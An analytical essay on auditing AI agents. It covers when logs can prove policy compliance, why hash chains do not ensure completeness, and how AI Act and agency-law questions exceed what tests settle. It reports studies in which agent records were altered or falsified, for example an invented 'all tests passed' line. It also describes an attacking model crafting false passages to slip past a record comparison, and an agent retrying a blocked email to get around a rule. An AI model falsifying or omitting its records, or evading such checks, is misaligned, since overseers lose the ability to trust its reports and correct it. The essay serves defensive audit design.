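Zhao works through an example of a firm whose agent has the same tools as the email agent. The records are constructed for teaching, and Zhao ran no agent. The firm's policy P-7, version 3, is close to the email rule. It requires a signed-in person to approve a grant before an external email with an attachment goes out. The grant names the recipient and the file's digest, and may cover several documents for the same recipient.

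The auditable version of the firm's statement is that, in March 2026, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm complied with this policy. The records are the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Under the decision rule, one authenticated violation contradicts the claim. Evidence supports the claim only if it shows that the records include every such email and that each one complied. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

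| State | Evidence | Verdict on the email | Effect on the March claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's tool list and approval settings | No email to judge | Undecidable |
| B, email tx-19 | All three logs agree on the recipient and file, and the server recorded an earlier approval | Complies | Not enough to support it |
| C, email tx-23 | The chat interface logged a confirmation and the gateway logged the delivery, but the complete grant log has no matching grant | Violates P-7 | Contradicted |
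| D, email tx-31 | The agent's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour no longer exists | Undecidable | Leaves it unsettled |
| E, a fourth email | The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four | Undecidable | Leaves it unsettled |

With all the evidence together, the March claim is contradicted, because tx-23 alone is enough. Without tx-23 it would be undecidable.

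State A shows the limit of configuration as evidence, because settings contain no record of emails. In State B, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. These timestamps reliably show that approval came before delivery only if the two clocks agree to within four seconds. Clock differences also affect measurements of revocation delay.

The verdict in State C depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. Someone using an employee's account, Alvarez's, apparently clicked "confirm" before the agent emailed the file to a press address. The agent's own interface recorded that click, but P-7 requires a grant from the authorisation server. The verdict doesn't show what Alvarez intended or who is legally responsible. It holds only if the grant log is complete for the whole period in which a covering grant could have been issued. If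 the hour missing in State D had fallen within that period, a grant approved then might have covered tx-23, and whether the email complied with P-7 would be undecidable too.

The surviving records for tx-31 contain no grant, but one may have existed, so it would be a mistake to call the email a violation. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault.

State E has at least three possible explanations. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The firm could avoid this uncertainty next time by having the gateway record which program sent each message.

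*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant log entry, an auditor can't determine from the log whether the rule was followed, however many entries there are. Its example is a log that lists every call to a database but omits the queries and the returned data. An auditor can count the calls but can't tell whether any of them read a forbidden table.

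### Two histories with the same log

State E raises a more general problem. Suppose the agent sends three emails in March, the first two with valid grants and the third without one, and its log omits the third. The log would be identical if the agent had sent only the first two, but the claim would then be true instead of false.

An auditor who reads only this log has to give the same verdict for both histories. "Undecidable" is the only verdict that avoids a mistake, because "supported" would be wrong for the first history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the second.

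In symbols, let *R*(*w*) be the records that the auditor reads in history *w*, and let *d* be the decision rule. If *R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂), then

*d*(*R*(*w*₁)) = *d*(*R*(*w*₂)).

A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. If the claim is true in *w*₁ and false in *w*₂, a sound rule must return "undecidable" for both.

A log written only by the audited party can never support a claim about every action, such as the claim that none was forbidden. For any history in which the claim is true, there is another with the same log in which the agent also took one forbidden action and left it out. A sound rule for judging the claim from the log therefore can't return "supported", even if every entry is accurate.

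Zhao's proofs make three main assumptions:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its records but never records an action it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately records what passes through it, and the audited party can't alter those records.
- An approval recorded for a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

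The first assumption matters for tx-23 because people may share the agent's mail account, so the gateway's log alone doesn't establish that the agent sent the email. The agent's own entry is enough to establish this if the agent never invents entries. A team has little reason to invent a violation, but faulty software could still produce a false entry. The second assumption needs evidence about the organisation. If the team that runs the agent also administers the gateway, the gateway's log isn't independent, even though a different program writes it.

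### Three conditions for support

One email can contradict the March claim because the claim covers every email. If the records establish that the agent sent an email that required a grant, and the complete grant log contains no such grant, the claim is false in every history that fits those records. This holds however many other emails complied or other records are missing. Supporting the claim is harder because the records must rule out a violation anywhere in the month. Zhao derives three necessary conditions for support and proves each one using a second history with the same records.

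To support a claim that an agent took no forbidden action, an auditor needs evidence that no such action went unrecorded. One way to provide it is a record that the audited party doesn't write. If the agent could take a forbidden action without changing any independent record, the auditor couldn't tell whether it had done so.

**Authorisation bound to arguments.** The independent records must show that a person approved the particular action, including the details that determine its effect. If the server's log contains only "email approved at 10:02", an auditor can't tell from it whether the employee approved sending the file to the auditor or to a stranger. According to Zhao, an IETF working-group draft on identity management for AI agents has this gap because its seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not arguments such as the recipient.

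Auditors need to check the completeness of records separately from their integrity. Integrity means that nobody has changed the entries since the agent wrote them, while completeness means that every action has an entry. If the agent sends an email without recording it, the signatures on its other entries remain valid, so checking them can't reveal the omission.

Meeting all three conditions may still not be enough, because the gateway's log is also incomplete if an email can bypass the gateway. A verdict of "supported" therefore relies on the separate evidence that the agent can't do this. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which relies on Zhao's result, requires a decision record to state what it does not establish. An audit of the March emails could state that it does not cover files that left by other routes, such as public links.

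### What a hash chain protects

Vendors often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. Most use a hash chain, in which each entry's digest also covers the digest before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and H is the function that computes the digest. If someone later changes the fifth entry, its digest changes, and so does every digest after it. But anyone who controls the whole log can change the fifth entry and recompute the rest of the chain. To detect this, somebody outside the company has to hold a checkpoint, a copy of a recent digest.

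*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that publishes its checkpoints on a public blockchain. It groups events into batches and publishes only a single digest for each batch, which also depends on the previous batch. In tests with synthetic workloads, the prototype detected every edit, deletion, reordering and conflicting copy of the log, with no false alarms. It added a median of 48 microseconds per event, and publishing the checkpoints cost $2.30 per 100,000 events.

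Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. The recorder protects only the events that reach it, and an event that never reaches it leaves no gap in the numbering. The recorder also can't guarantee that new entries are true once an attacker controls the agent's machine. More frequent checkpoints limit how much history such an attacker can rewrite, but they don't make the new entries more reliable.

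### How well readers detect a false record

An experienced reader might notice a problem in a log even without an independent record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for records written by the harness, the software that runs the agent.

A survey of sixteen deployed frameworks, mostly for coding agents, found that only the harness wrote records in all of them. Thirteen kept no log designed for auditing, and the other three kept an append-only log written by the harness. A language model made these judgements and had to cite source code for each one. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen, and neither model found a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Human annotators did not check this property.

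For the reading test, five harnesses each ran fourteen coding tasks twice. Dai and colleagues then copied 115 of the resulting records and altered each copy in one place by removing a passage, changing one, or adding one that described something that never happened. They refined the alterations until a model comparing the two versions side by side could no longer identify the altered one significantly more often than chance. Three language models and a panel of twenty people then judged the records one at a time.

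| Reader | Altered records noticed | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini noticed the most alterations partly because it was quick to call any record altered. Newer models may be better at noticing clumsy changes, but a careful omission can leave nothing for a reader to notice. When Dai and colleagues had a harness omit the model's reply from the record during the run, Claude called 7 of 14 such records unfaithful, but it also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful.

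The same readers usually named the fault that the agent was working on. Claude did so in 91 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 81 per cent and Gemini in 74 per cent. But all three overstated the share of their citations that were corroborated by something other than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. If an organisation has a model summarise its agent logs, the explanation of an incident could therefore be convincing but rest mostly on the agent's own account.

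### What a second writer adds

Dai and colleagues then added a second record, a ledger outside the harness's control. It logs the messages between the harness and the model, the programs the harness starts, and the files it changes. A mechanical comparison checks for anything that appears in only one of the two records.

In the simplest test, Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in 14 it added an invented statement that all the tests had passed. The hash chain flagged none of these 28 faults, while comparing the records with the ledger revealed them all. Zhao cites these figures from an earlier version of the study, and they are unchanged in the current one. They illustrate the difference between integrity and completeness well, but the hash chain could not have caught these faults, because a harness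 that writes a false entry also computes a valid digest for it. The test also used only one harness and faults that the researchers had chosen.

Their later tests are better evidence of how the comparison would perform in an audit:

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records flagged in error |
|---|---|---|
| New records, with another vendor's model driving the agent | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
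| A third vendor's model, with all rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same rules on two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The first row's figure of one false alarm is too favourable, because Dai and colleagues read these records before writing some of the exemptions, which cover text that a harness may legitimately add. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the comparison flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. The other two rows don't have this problem.

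The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In the third vendor's runs, the saved records omitted 37 of 412 tool calls, including some rejected for other reasons, and 19 of the 28 runs were missing at least one call. Every remaining entry was accurate, so a reader had no reason to suspect a gap.

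Comparing a record with a second one can still miss false passages. Dai and colleagues gave an attacking model the comparison rules and asked it to add false passages that would escape detection. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record. After a small repair, it caught all 50 attempts in a second round but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

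In another experiment, the harness sent the model a false message saying that a failing test had passed. The ledger of messages included the false message because the harness had really sent it. The log of programs contained the test program's report of failure, which exposed the false message in all 11 runs where the harness sent one. There were no false alarms in the 14 runs without one. For the email agent, this is a reason to keep the mail gateway's record of deliveries as well as a record of the agent's messages to its tools.

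The company that runs the agent often runs the second writer too, so it could rewrite both records. Dai and colleagues therefore checked the ledger against an outside source, the model provider, whose stored copies of all 708 calls in one set of runs matched it exactly. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an Internet-Draft, goes further by having the user, the agent and the outside service each write their own records, linked by shared identifiers. The archive is separate from the agent because an agent's records of itself cannot alone settle a dispute with a third party.

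In their example, a traveller asks for a cheap flight and receives a non-refundable business-class ticket after the request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent. With records from every party, the traveller could find out which agent changed the request. The draft also allows each agent to run its own archive and exchange records with the others, which is simpler but requires more trust in each operator. Mih adds that in a dispute, someone with no stake in the outcome should be able to verify the records.

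### Why a clean month is weak evidence of prevention

If the auditor matches every delivery in March with a valid grant and has good evidence that the gateway's log is complete, this supports the claim that every delivery that month was authorised. It doesn't show that the enforcement point would have stopped a forbidden email.

If every email delivered in March had a grant, the deliveries, grants and agent log can't show whether the grant check was working. They would be the same if an administrator had switched off the check on the first day and the agent had happened to request only emails that had grants. A longer period without violations makes it more likely that the agent rarely tries anything forbidden, but that is evidence about the agent's behaviour, not about the check.

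Records of refused attempts can distinguish these histories. Suppose the enforcement point's log shows that at 14:07 on 12 March it refused a request to send the payroll file to a stranger because no grant existed, and the gateway delivered no such message. Then the control was on at that moment and stopped that request. To show this, the entry must include the proposed recipient and file, the decision, the reason and the policy version. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder stores the proposed action separately from the action that ran, and records whether each policy check allowed, denied or escalated the action.

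The auditor can also reconcile refusals by checking that no refused email appears in the delivery log, and should also look at any delivered email that closely resembles a refused one. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the successful email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

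Sources disagree on whether to log an agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers may prohibit customers from logging it. For a rule such as P-7, a record of the proposed call and the decision is enough. Reasoning may help investigators find the cause of an incident, but a plan the agent abandoned before making a call did not test the enforcement point.

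A log with no refusals may mean that the agent attempted nothing forbidden, that the control was off, or that the software discarded the refusals, as SWE-agent did with rejected calls. The company can resolve this ambiguity by planting a forbidden request every day, such as an email that sends a dummy file to an outside address the company owns. The log should then contain that refusal each day, and the company knows to investigate if it is missing. These planted requests are negative tests run in production and have the usual limits of such tests.

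### The privacy cost of fuller logs

The records that can settle a claim about what an agent did also contain sensitive information. Khan and Kumar K S searched the raw logs of their 45 coding sessions for text that looked like passwords or access tokens, and found it in 1,326 records from 16 of the sessions. Anyone who can read such a log may be able to use any credentials in it to get around the agent's controls. A second system that keeps its own record adds to the exposure. For example, a ledger of all messages to and from the model would contain the payroll file whenever the agent read it.

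Zhao suggests that the second record keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For P-7, these include the recipient, the file's digest, the time and an identifier for the sender, but not the text of the email. Khan and Kumar K S built a similar log that stores no content. It was a fifth the size of the raw logs, and their search found no credentials in it.

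Removing too much from the log makes rules undecidable again. If the log omitted the recipient, the auditor could not match any email with its grant. Replacing the address with a digest would allow matching but give little privacy, because anyone could compute the digests of likely addresses and compare them. A rule such as "discloses no identifying information" cannot be checked from any set of fields until people define its terms.

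Encryption lets a company keep the content without exposing all of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events receives three keys and can't read the rest. However, the keys for a batch all derive from one batch key, so anyone who obtains it, for example through a court order, can read the whole batch. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends separate views of the record for different readers. Auditors would see policy versions and the scope of credentials, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, its stated basis, the provider responsible and how to seek a remedy.

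Surapani and colleagues consider the balance between complete logs and data minimisation unresolved, especially where several organisations need to reconstruct the same events. Deciding how long to keep records involves a similar choice. If the firm deletes its grant log after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in May can no longer check whether the March emails complied. The firm should decide how long its claims must remain checkable before it sets a deletion date.

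## Organisational and legal questions that deterministic tests cannot settle

A complete grant log can show that Alvarez's account approved every email in March, but not whether Alvarez had the authority to approve them or whether the approvals met a legal duty. Better logging won't settle either question, because the answers depend on decisions people make outside the system.

### Where calculation stops

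Mih draws the determinism boundary, between what a program can compute and what people must define, by treating the verification of a set of records as a function:

verify(*R*, *M*, *Q*, *S*) → (results, verdict) or a refusal.

*R* is the set of records. *M* is a manifest that specifies which records the case requires, who must supply each one and how their separate verdicts combine. *Q* defines the checks that compare one record with another, and *S* fixes the versions of the formats and vocabularies in force. Two correct implementations must return the same output for the same inputs. A language model may have written some of the records, but the verification must not use one.

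With these inputs, a program can recompute a digest to confirm that an email record cites the right grant, and it can derive the overall verdict. It can't supply the definitions:

- Whether two records name the same actor. The grant log may identify an approver as "m.alvarez" and the payroll system as "employee 4471". Neither record contains the link, so someone has to define it, for example as a match in the staff directory.
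- What a status word means. "Conditional" could mean that an approval is still pending or that it comes with a spending limit. Mih requires a fixed list that translates each system's terms into a shared vocabulary.
- How verdicts combine. If the grant is valid but the record of a delegation is missing, the manifest has to determine the result. Mih wants a defined result for every combination, including missing records, but leaves the details to a later revision.

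Two companies may also have different manifests for the same transaction. Someone has to decide which one applies before the verification starts.

Once people have defined a term as a deterministic check, testers can write positive, negative and must-fail cases for it. If "same actor" means "same employee number in the directory on the day of the action", a tester can submit two accounts with different numbers and expect a mismatch. A pass shows that the program applies the definition correctly, but the definition itself may still be poor, since an employee number doesn't show who was using the account.

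### An independent manager approves

Suppose a company's policy is that "a manager independent of the requester approves" every payment. For a payment *x*, a programmer might write this as

∃*k*: signed(*k*, *x*) < commit(*x*) ∧ role(*k*) = manager ∧ *k* ≠ requester(*x*),

where *k* is a user account. The control should refuse a payment if only an ordinary employee has signed it, if the only manager who signed is also the requester, or if the manager's signature comes too late. It should allow a payment that another manager's account signed in time. If all four tests pass, they support the claim that an account with the manager role, other than the requester's, signed before the payment. The written policy claims more than this.

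The role may not match the company's delegation of authority. An administrator might have given project managers the "manager" role to let them approve holidays, although the delegation table gives them no power over payments. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, report a similar mismatch in a production system whose agents checked the identity of applicants for consumer credit. Access reviews found service accounts with permissions that no role justified, because the roles were designed for human employees with job descriptions. A program can compare a list of roles with a delegation table, but only someone with authority over the table can decide whether "manager" includes a project manager or a temporary stand-in.

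The requester's and manager's accounts may not belong to independent people. One person may control both, or the requester may know the manager's password. Even two different people may not be independent if the manager reports to the requester or earns a bonus on the same deal. The company could extend the formula to require different employee numbers and no reporting line between the two, and testers could check both conditions. But the directory may be out of date, and it doesn't record private financial interests. Investigating those interests requires interviews and conflict-of-interest declarations.

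The policy may also differ from what the law requires. When a US lender refuses credit, the reasons it gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Guda and colleagues point out that a prompt injection could alter an agent's decision so that the stated reasons are not the real ones. The lender would then have broken the rule even if an independent manager had approved every refusal.

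A verifier should give these claims separate verdicts, because a single "pass" for the whole policy can hide an unresolved claim. Suppose the four tests pass, but a project manager approved two of last month's payments and the delegation table doesn't mention project managers. The tests support the claim about accounts, but the claim that someone with authority approved every payment can't be decided until the table's owner settles whether project managers had that authority.

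### Purposes and identifying information

Under the purpose limitation principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. A shop could apply this to an agent by requiring a purpose label on every database query. A test can show that the database does not return customers' delivery addresses for a query labelled "marketing".

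The test doesn't show that a query labelled "delivery" was for a delivery, particularly if the agent chose the label. The shop can reduce this risk by taking the label from the workflow that started the task. It still has to decide whether using delivery addresses to choose the site of a new branch is compatible with the original purpose. The GDPR lists factors to consider, including the link between the two purposes and the consequences for the customers, but gives no formula for weighing them.

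The rule "discloses no identifying information" needs a definition. A company might define it as "contains no name, address or account number from the customer database" and test it with invented customers. A message about "the village's only heart surgeon" would pass, but anyone who lives there would know who it meant. Adding job titles to the list would catch this message but also block many harmless ones. Whether a message identifies someone depends partly on what the recipient already knows, and the message doesn't contain that information. The company has to decide what knowledge to assume the recipient has. Testers can then give people or programs that knowledge and measure how often they identify the customer.

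### Logs and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in areas listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain systems that are part of products covered by the laws in Annex I. An agent that ranks job applicants would usually be high-risk, but one that only emails budget files usually would not.

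The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

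The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it. A test can show that the system writes logs automatically, but someone has to work out how the system could cause harm before judging whether it logs the relevant events. For the agent that ranks applicants, a change to its ranking instructions would probably be relevant.

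Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the system must enable them to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Tests can cover only part of each item:

| What overseers must be able to do | What a test can show | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | An anomaly planted by the tester appears on the monitoring page | Whether the overseers understand what it means |
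| Remain aware that people tend to over-rely on such systems | A warning appears | Whether they still take it seriously after a month |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation accompanies each output | Whether they interpret it correctly |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override changes the result | Whether they have the time and standing to use it |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The stop command brings the system to a defined state | Whether that state is safe for the people affected |

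Studies of the overseers can answer some of the questions in the last column, if the judgements in those studies are themselves reliable.

Companies should base their tests on the text of Article 14, since a paraphrase can change the requirement being tested. Guda and colleagues, for example, summarise the article as requiring overseers to have actual authority to halt the system in any situation. In the article, "in any particular situation" applies to the ability to disregard or override the output. The ability to stop the system is a separate item, and both abilities depend on what is appropriate and proportionate.

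Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) argues that approval checkpoints assume an agent that acts, pauses and waits. An agent that writes a report may search, evaluate sources and delegate work in one continuous run, so it may have made the important choices before it reaches a checkpoint. This objection is weaker for individual effects such as emails and payments, which an enforcement point can stop one by one, than for judgements that build up during the run. For example, a person who approves the final ranking of applicants may never learn that the agent discarded half of them at the first step.

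### Tables that map tests to legal articles

Some organisations publish crosswalks, tables that match technical controls with legal provisions. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* includes one for the Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT), which intercepts agents' actions and checks them against policy. The toolkit has nine files of conformance tests, one for each of its specifications, and three levels of conformance: Baseline, Standard and Advanced. Three rows of the crosswalk show the difficulty:

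| Legal provision | Level | Matching feature | What the feature leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Baseline | A hash-chained audit log | Whether the log contains the relevant events |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Standard | Decisions that can send an action to a person for approval | Whether that person can understand, override and stop the system |
| HIPAA, the US health privacy law, "minimum necessary" rule | Standard | A policy on health information that applies to every tool call | Whether the policy allows only the minimum necessary |

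The crosswalk describes Article 12 as covering "tamper-evident logging", but the article doesn't mention tamper evidence. A log might therefore comply without a hash chain, and having one might not be enough if the log omits events that matter.

The test behind the Article 14 row checks that the policy engine always returns one of five permitted decisions, two of which can lead to human approval. The organisation that deploys the toolkit has to route those two decisions to people. The engine would pass the test even if the approval requests went to a mailbox that nobody reads.

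A passing test establishes compliance with an article only if the test shows that the software has some property, the organisation's own deployment keeps that property, and the property is what the article requires for that use. AGT's tests mainly provide evidence for the first condition. The documented commands run them on the toolkit's own packages, so the results would be the same for a company whose agent has a second, unchecked route to the mail server. To list an implementation at Baseline or Standard level, Microsoft asks for passing test results, at least one deployment (which can be an evaluation), a named contact and acceptance of its process for reporting security flaws. None of these listing conditions requires a search for bypasses.

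Microsoft calls the crosswalk "indicative" and leaves each organisation's legal team to decide what is sufficient. That caveat is easy to lose when someone copies a row into a sales presentation, especially because the column heading refers to what conformance "satisfies".

Under the AI Act, if a system complies with a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published, or with common specifications that the Commission has adopted, the authorities must presume that it meets the requirements those documents cover. Passing a vendor's test suite doesn't create this presumption.

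A crosswalk is most useful as an index. A lawyer can use it to find which mechanism to examine for Article 12, and may discover that an article has no matching control. Failed tests are also useful. If a test shows that the policy engine allows actions when it encounters an error, the company can't cite the engine's fail-closed behaviour as part of its risk management. Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* (2026) is more cautious and maps controls to principles, for example logging to accountability, safety and security. Readers are less likely to mistake such a table for proof of compliance, but a company preparing for an Article 12 inspection would still have to do the legal analysis itself.

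### Bound after revocation

A company can stop every later action by its agent and still be bound by a deal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US common law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. In law, an agent is someone who acts for another, called the principal. An agent has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the action. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal and that belief can be traced to the principal's conduct.

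Ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts until the third party dealing with the agent can no longer reasonably believe that it still has actual authority.

In the Ninth Circuit case *Roberts v. Pacific Spine Specialists* (2017), a doctor named Warren Roberts authorised his lawyer on 17 October 2014 to offer a settlement that would end a lawsuit without payment to anyone. Three days later he emailed the lawyer asking him not to dismiss the case until they had spoken. The other side, which didn't know about the email, accepted the offer. The court held that Roberts was bound whether or not the email had revoked the lawyer's authority. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but it applies the Restatement's rule directly.

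Suppose a purchasing agent sends a supplier an offer on Monday under a valid grant. The company revokes the grant on Tuesday, which disables every token and blocks every queued message. Nobody tells the supplier, and it accepts the offer on Wednesday. The revocation test passes because the agent did nothing after the revocation, but the company may still have a contract with the supplier.

The doctrine may not apply to software in the same way, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons and an AI agent isn't a legal person. However, the definition of apparent authority also covers an "other actor". Courts may also reach a similar result by treating the software's messages as the company's own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a case about misleading information rather than revoked authority, in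 which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

A company can keep a list of outsiders who have dealt with the agent and test that revoking the agent's authority sends each of them a notice and withdraws any open offers. But a court would have to decide whether a supplier that overlooked the notice could still reasonably rely on the agent.

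### Should legal rules become code?

Some lawyers and engineers want to reduce these uncertainties by writing legal rules in a form that computers can apply. Existing protocols can establish that an agent was technically authorised, but Blycha and colleagues argue that they can't establish who is legally responsible or whether anyone validly granted the authority. Courts can answer these questions, but slowly and after the event. In the Autonomy Under Law Architecture that Blycha and colleagues propose, a registry would link each AI agent to a responsible legal person, machine-readable legal instruments would govern what the agent may do, and the system would evaluate each act under the law in force at that moment.

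Code also makes rules more precise and consistent. A programmer who encodes a deadline has to choose between "before" and "no later than", which exposes an ambiguity that a written policy can leave hidden. The same facts then produce the same decision in every office, and a solver can check the rules for contradictions before anyone relies on them.

Critics object that many legal terms have what the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called an "open texture". His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park, which plainly covers cars, though people may reasonably disagree about bicycles or a toy car. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) raises a similar objection about fairness, proportionality and societal impact, which require judgement in context. Reducing them to a deterministic rule means simplifying the values behind them, and the programmer who chooses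 the simplification then decides, in practice, what the law means for everyone subject to the system.

A system that behaves consistently can also repeat a legal mistake across many cases. Blycha and colleagues cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that caused widespread harm without adequate legal control. It calculated welfare debts partly by spreading people's annual income evenly over fortnights, even if they had worked for only part of the year. A test that compared the program with its formula would have passed, even though the formula had no proper basis in law.

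Guda and colleagues wrote five requirements for their credit system's audit records and proved that a program can decide from a case's identifier whether the records meet all five. The proof covers only the requirements they chose, although they describe it as making compliance decidable. In the same deployment, a superseded policy remained in the document store, and the agents demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them. Internal auditors found the error, which adversarial testing had missed.

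Encoded rules need maintenance even when the underlying law stays the same. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance on how lenders that use AI should explain refusals of credit, and in 2025 it withdrew it. The regulation behind the guidance still requires specific and accurate reasons. A lender that had encoded the guidance would have to decide which of the encoded rules the regulation still supports, and it couldn't settle that by testing the existing code.

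The two sides disagree less about clear cases than their general arguments suggest. A €5,000 limit is easy to encode, unlike a duty to treat suppliers fairly. Where a term has both clear and disputed cases, the program can decide the clear ones and refer the rest to a person. For the email rule, it could treat everyone on the payroll as internal and everyone at a customer's domain as external, and refer cases involving contractors with company addresses to the policy's owner. This works only if people define the clear cases cautiously, because the program won't refer an unusual case that its rules classify as clear.

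### Which requirements belong in a runtime check

Koch offers a method for deciding which requirements to encode. A runtime guardrail, in Koch's terms, is a mechanism that allows, denies, delays, escalates or changes an action while the agent is running. Koch would reserve such guardrails for requirements that are observable, determinate and time-sensitive, and compares requirements on six criteria:

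| Criterion | Favours a runtime guardrail | Favours design, human review or audit |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | The harm must be prevented before the action | People can mainly assess the harm afterwards |
| Observability | A machine can observe the necessary facts beforehand | Important context is missing or emerges later |
| Determinacy | The policy can be a crisp rule | The policy needs open-ended interpretation |
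| Judgement | Little social or ethical judgement is necessary | Human judgement is central |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Someone can correct the action later |
| Evidence | Logs can clearly record and attribute the outcome | The evidence is ambiguous |

Koch applies the rubric to five requirements for a purchasing agent. A rule that only approved vendors may receive orders scores high, because the agent's software can look up the vendor before it sends the order. Human approval for purchases above €5,000 also scores high. Restricting the agent to the systems it needs scores high to medium, and keeping its actions attributable and replayable scores medium to high. The requirement that the ranking of suppliers be "fair, explainable, and contestable" scores low. Koch assigns it to the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

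The method also requires each control to be written as a tuple of seven elements,

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩,

which are the actor, the action, the resource it affects, the precondition, the control's decision, the evidence it leaves and the person or department accountable for it. For the payment policy, the actor is the payment agent and the precondition is that an independent manager has signed. Anyone who tries to write that precondition exactly has to define "independent". The tuple also names an owner who can be asked to supply the definition.

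A guardrail can score highly without covering the whole requirement. For purchases above €5,000, Koch lists an approval token, the requester's identity, a timestamp and an approval log as evidence. None of these shows that the approver was independent of the requester or had authority to approve the purchase. The company would do better to divide the requirement between the enforcement point, which can check the amount, the role and the two accounts before each purchase, and auditors, who compare the roles with the delegation table every quarter and investigate possible conflicts of interest.

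The rubric is a reasonable design aid, but Koch presents it as a heuristic and hasn't tested it on a deployed agent. It has no numerical scale and no rule for combining the six criteria, so two reviewers could place the same requirement differently, for example if one thinks a mistaken payment is easy to recover and the other doesn't. A company that uses the rubric should have at least two people apply it separately and then discuss any disagreements.

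## Human review and how to measure its reliability

When two people separately apply Koch's rubric, or make any other judgement about a control, comparing their answers shows where they disagree but not what they both missed. Human review can answer questions that no program can, but reviewers make mistakes, and an organisation that relies on them should estimate how often.

### Approving an action and judging the control

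An employee who approves an agent's emails is part of the control, so someone else should review whether it works. The employee needs to know about the recipient and file for each email, while the reviewer needs the policy, the test results and the history of approvals, including how often employees refuse.

In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27* requires government agencies to have people verify the design and implementation of their tests and, as a separate duty, to test whether human oversight and control of the system work.

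Four kinds of question need a reviewer:

- Fitness of the policy. The email rule covers attachments, and someone has to decide whether it should also cover a payroll summary in the body of a message.
- Meaning of terms. Someone has to decide who counts as external.
- Remaining risk. If a revoked token can keep working for an hour, someone with authority over the payroll data has to accept that hour or pay for a faster mechanism.
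- Adequacy of the test design. Mutation probes can show that a test suite misses a fault, but someone has to decide which faults the suite should be able to detect.

### How to run a review

A review needs a fixed question that evidence can answer. "Is the approval page good enough?" leaves too much to opinion. A better question is "Do employees who use this page refuse a file that differs from the one they meant to send?" The criteria must also be set before the reviewer looks at the evidence. For this question, they could be that the page displays the recipient, the file and its revision, and that employees refuse at least nine in ten wrong files in a trial.

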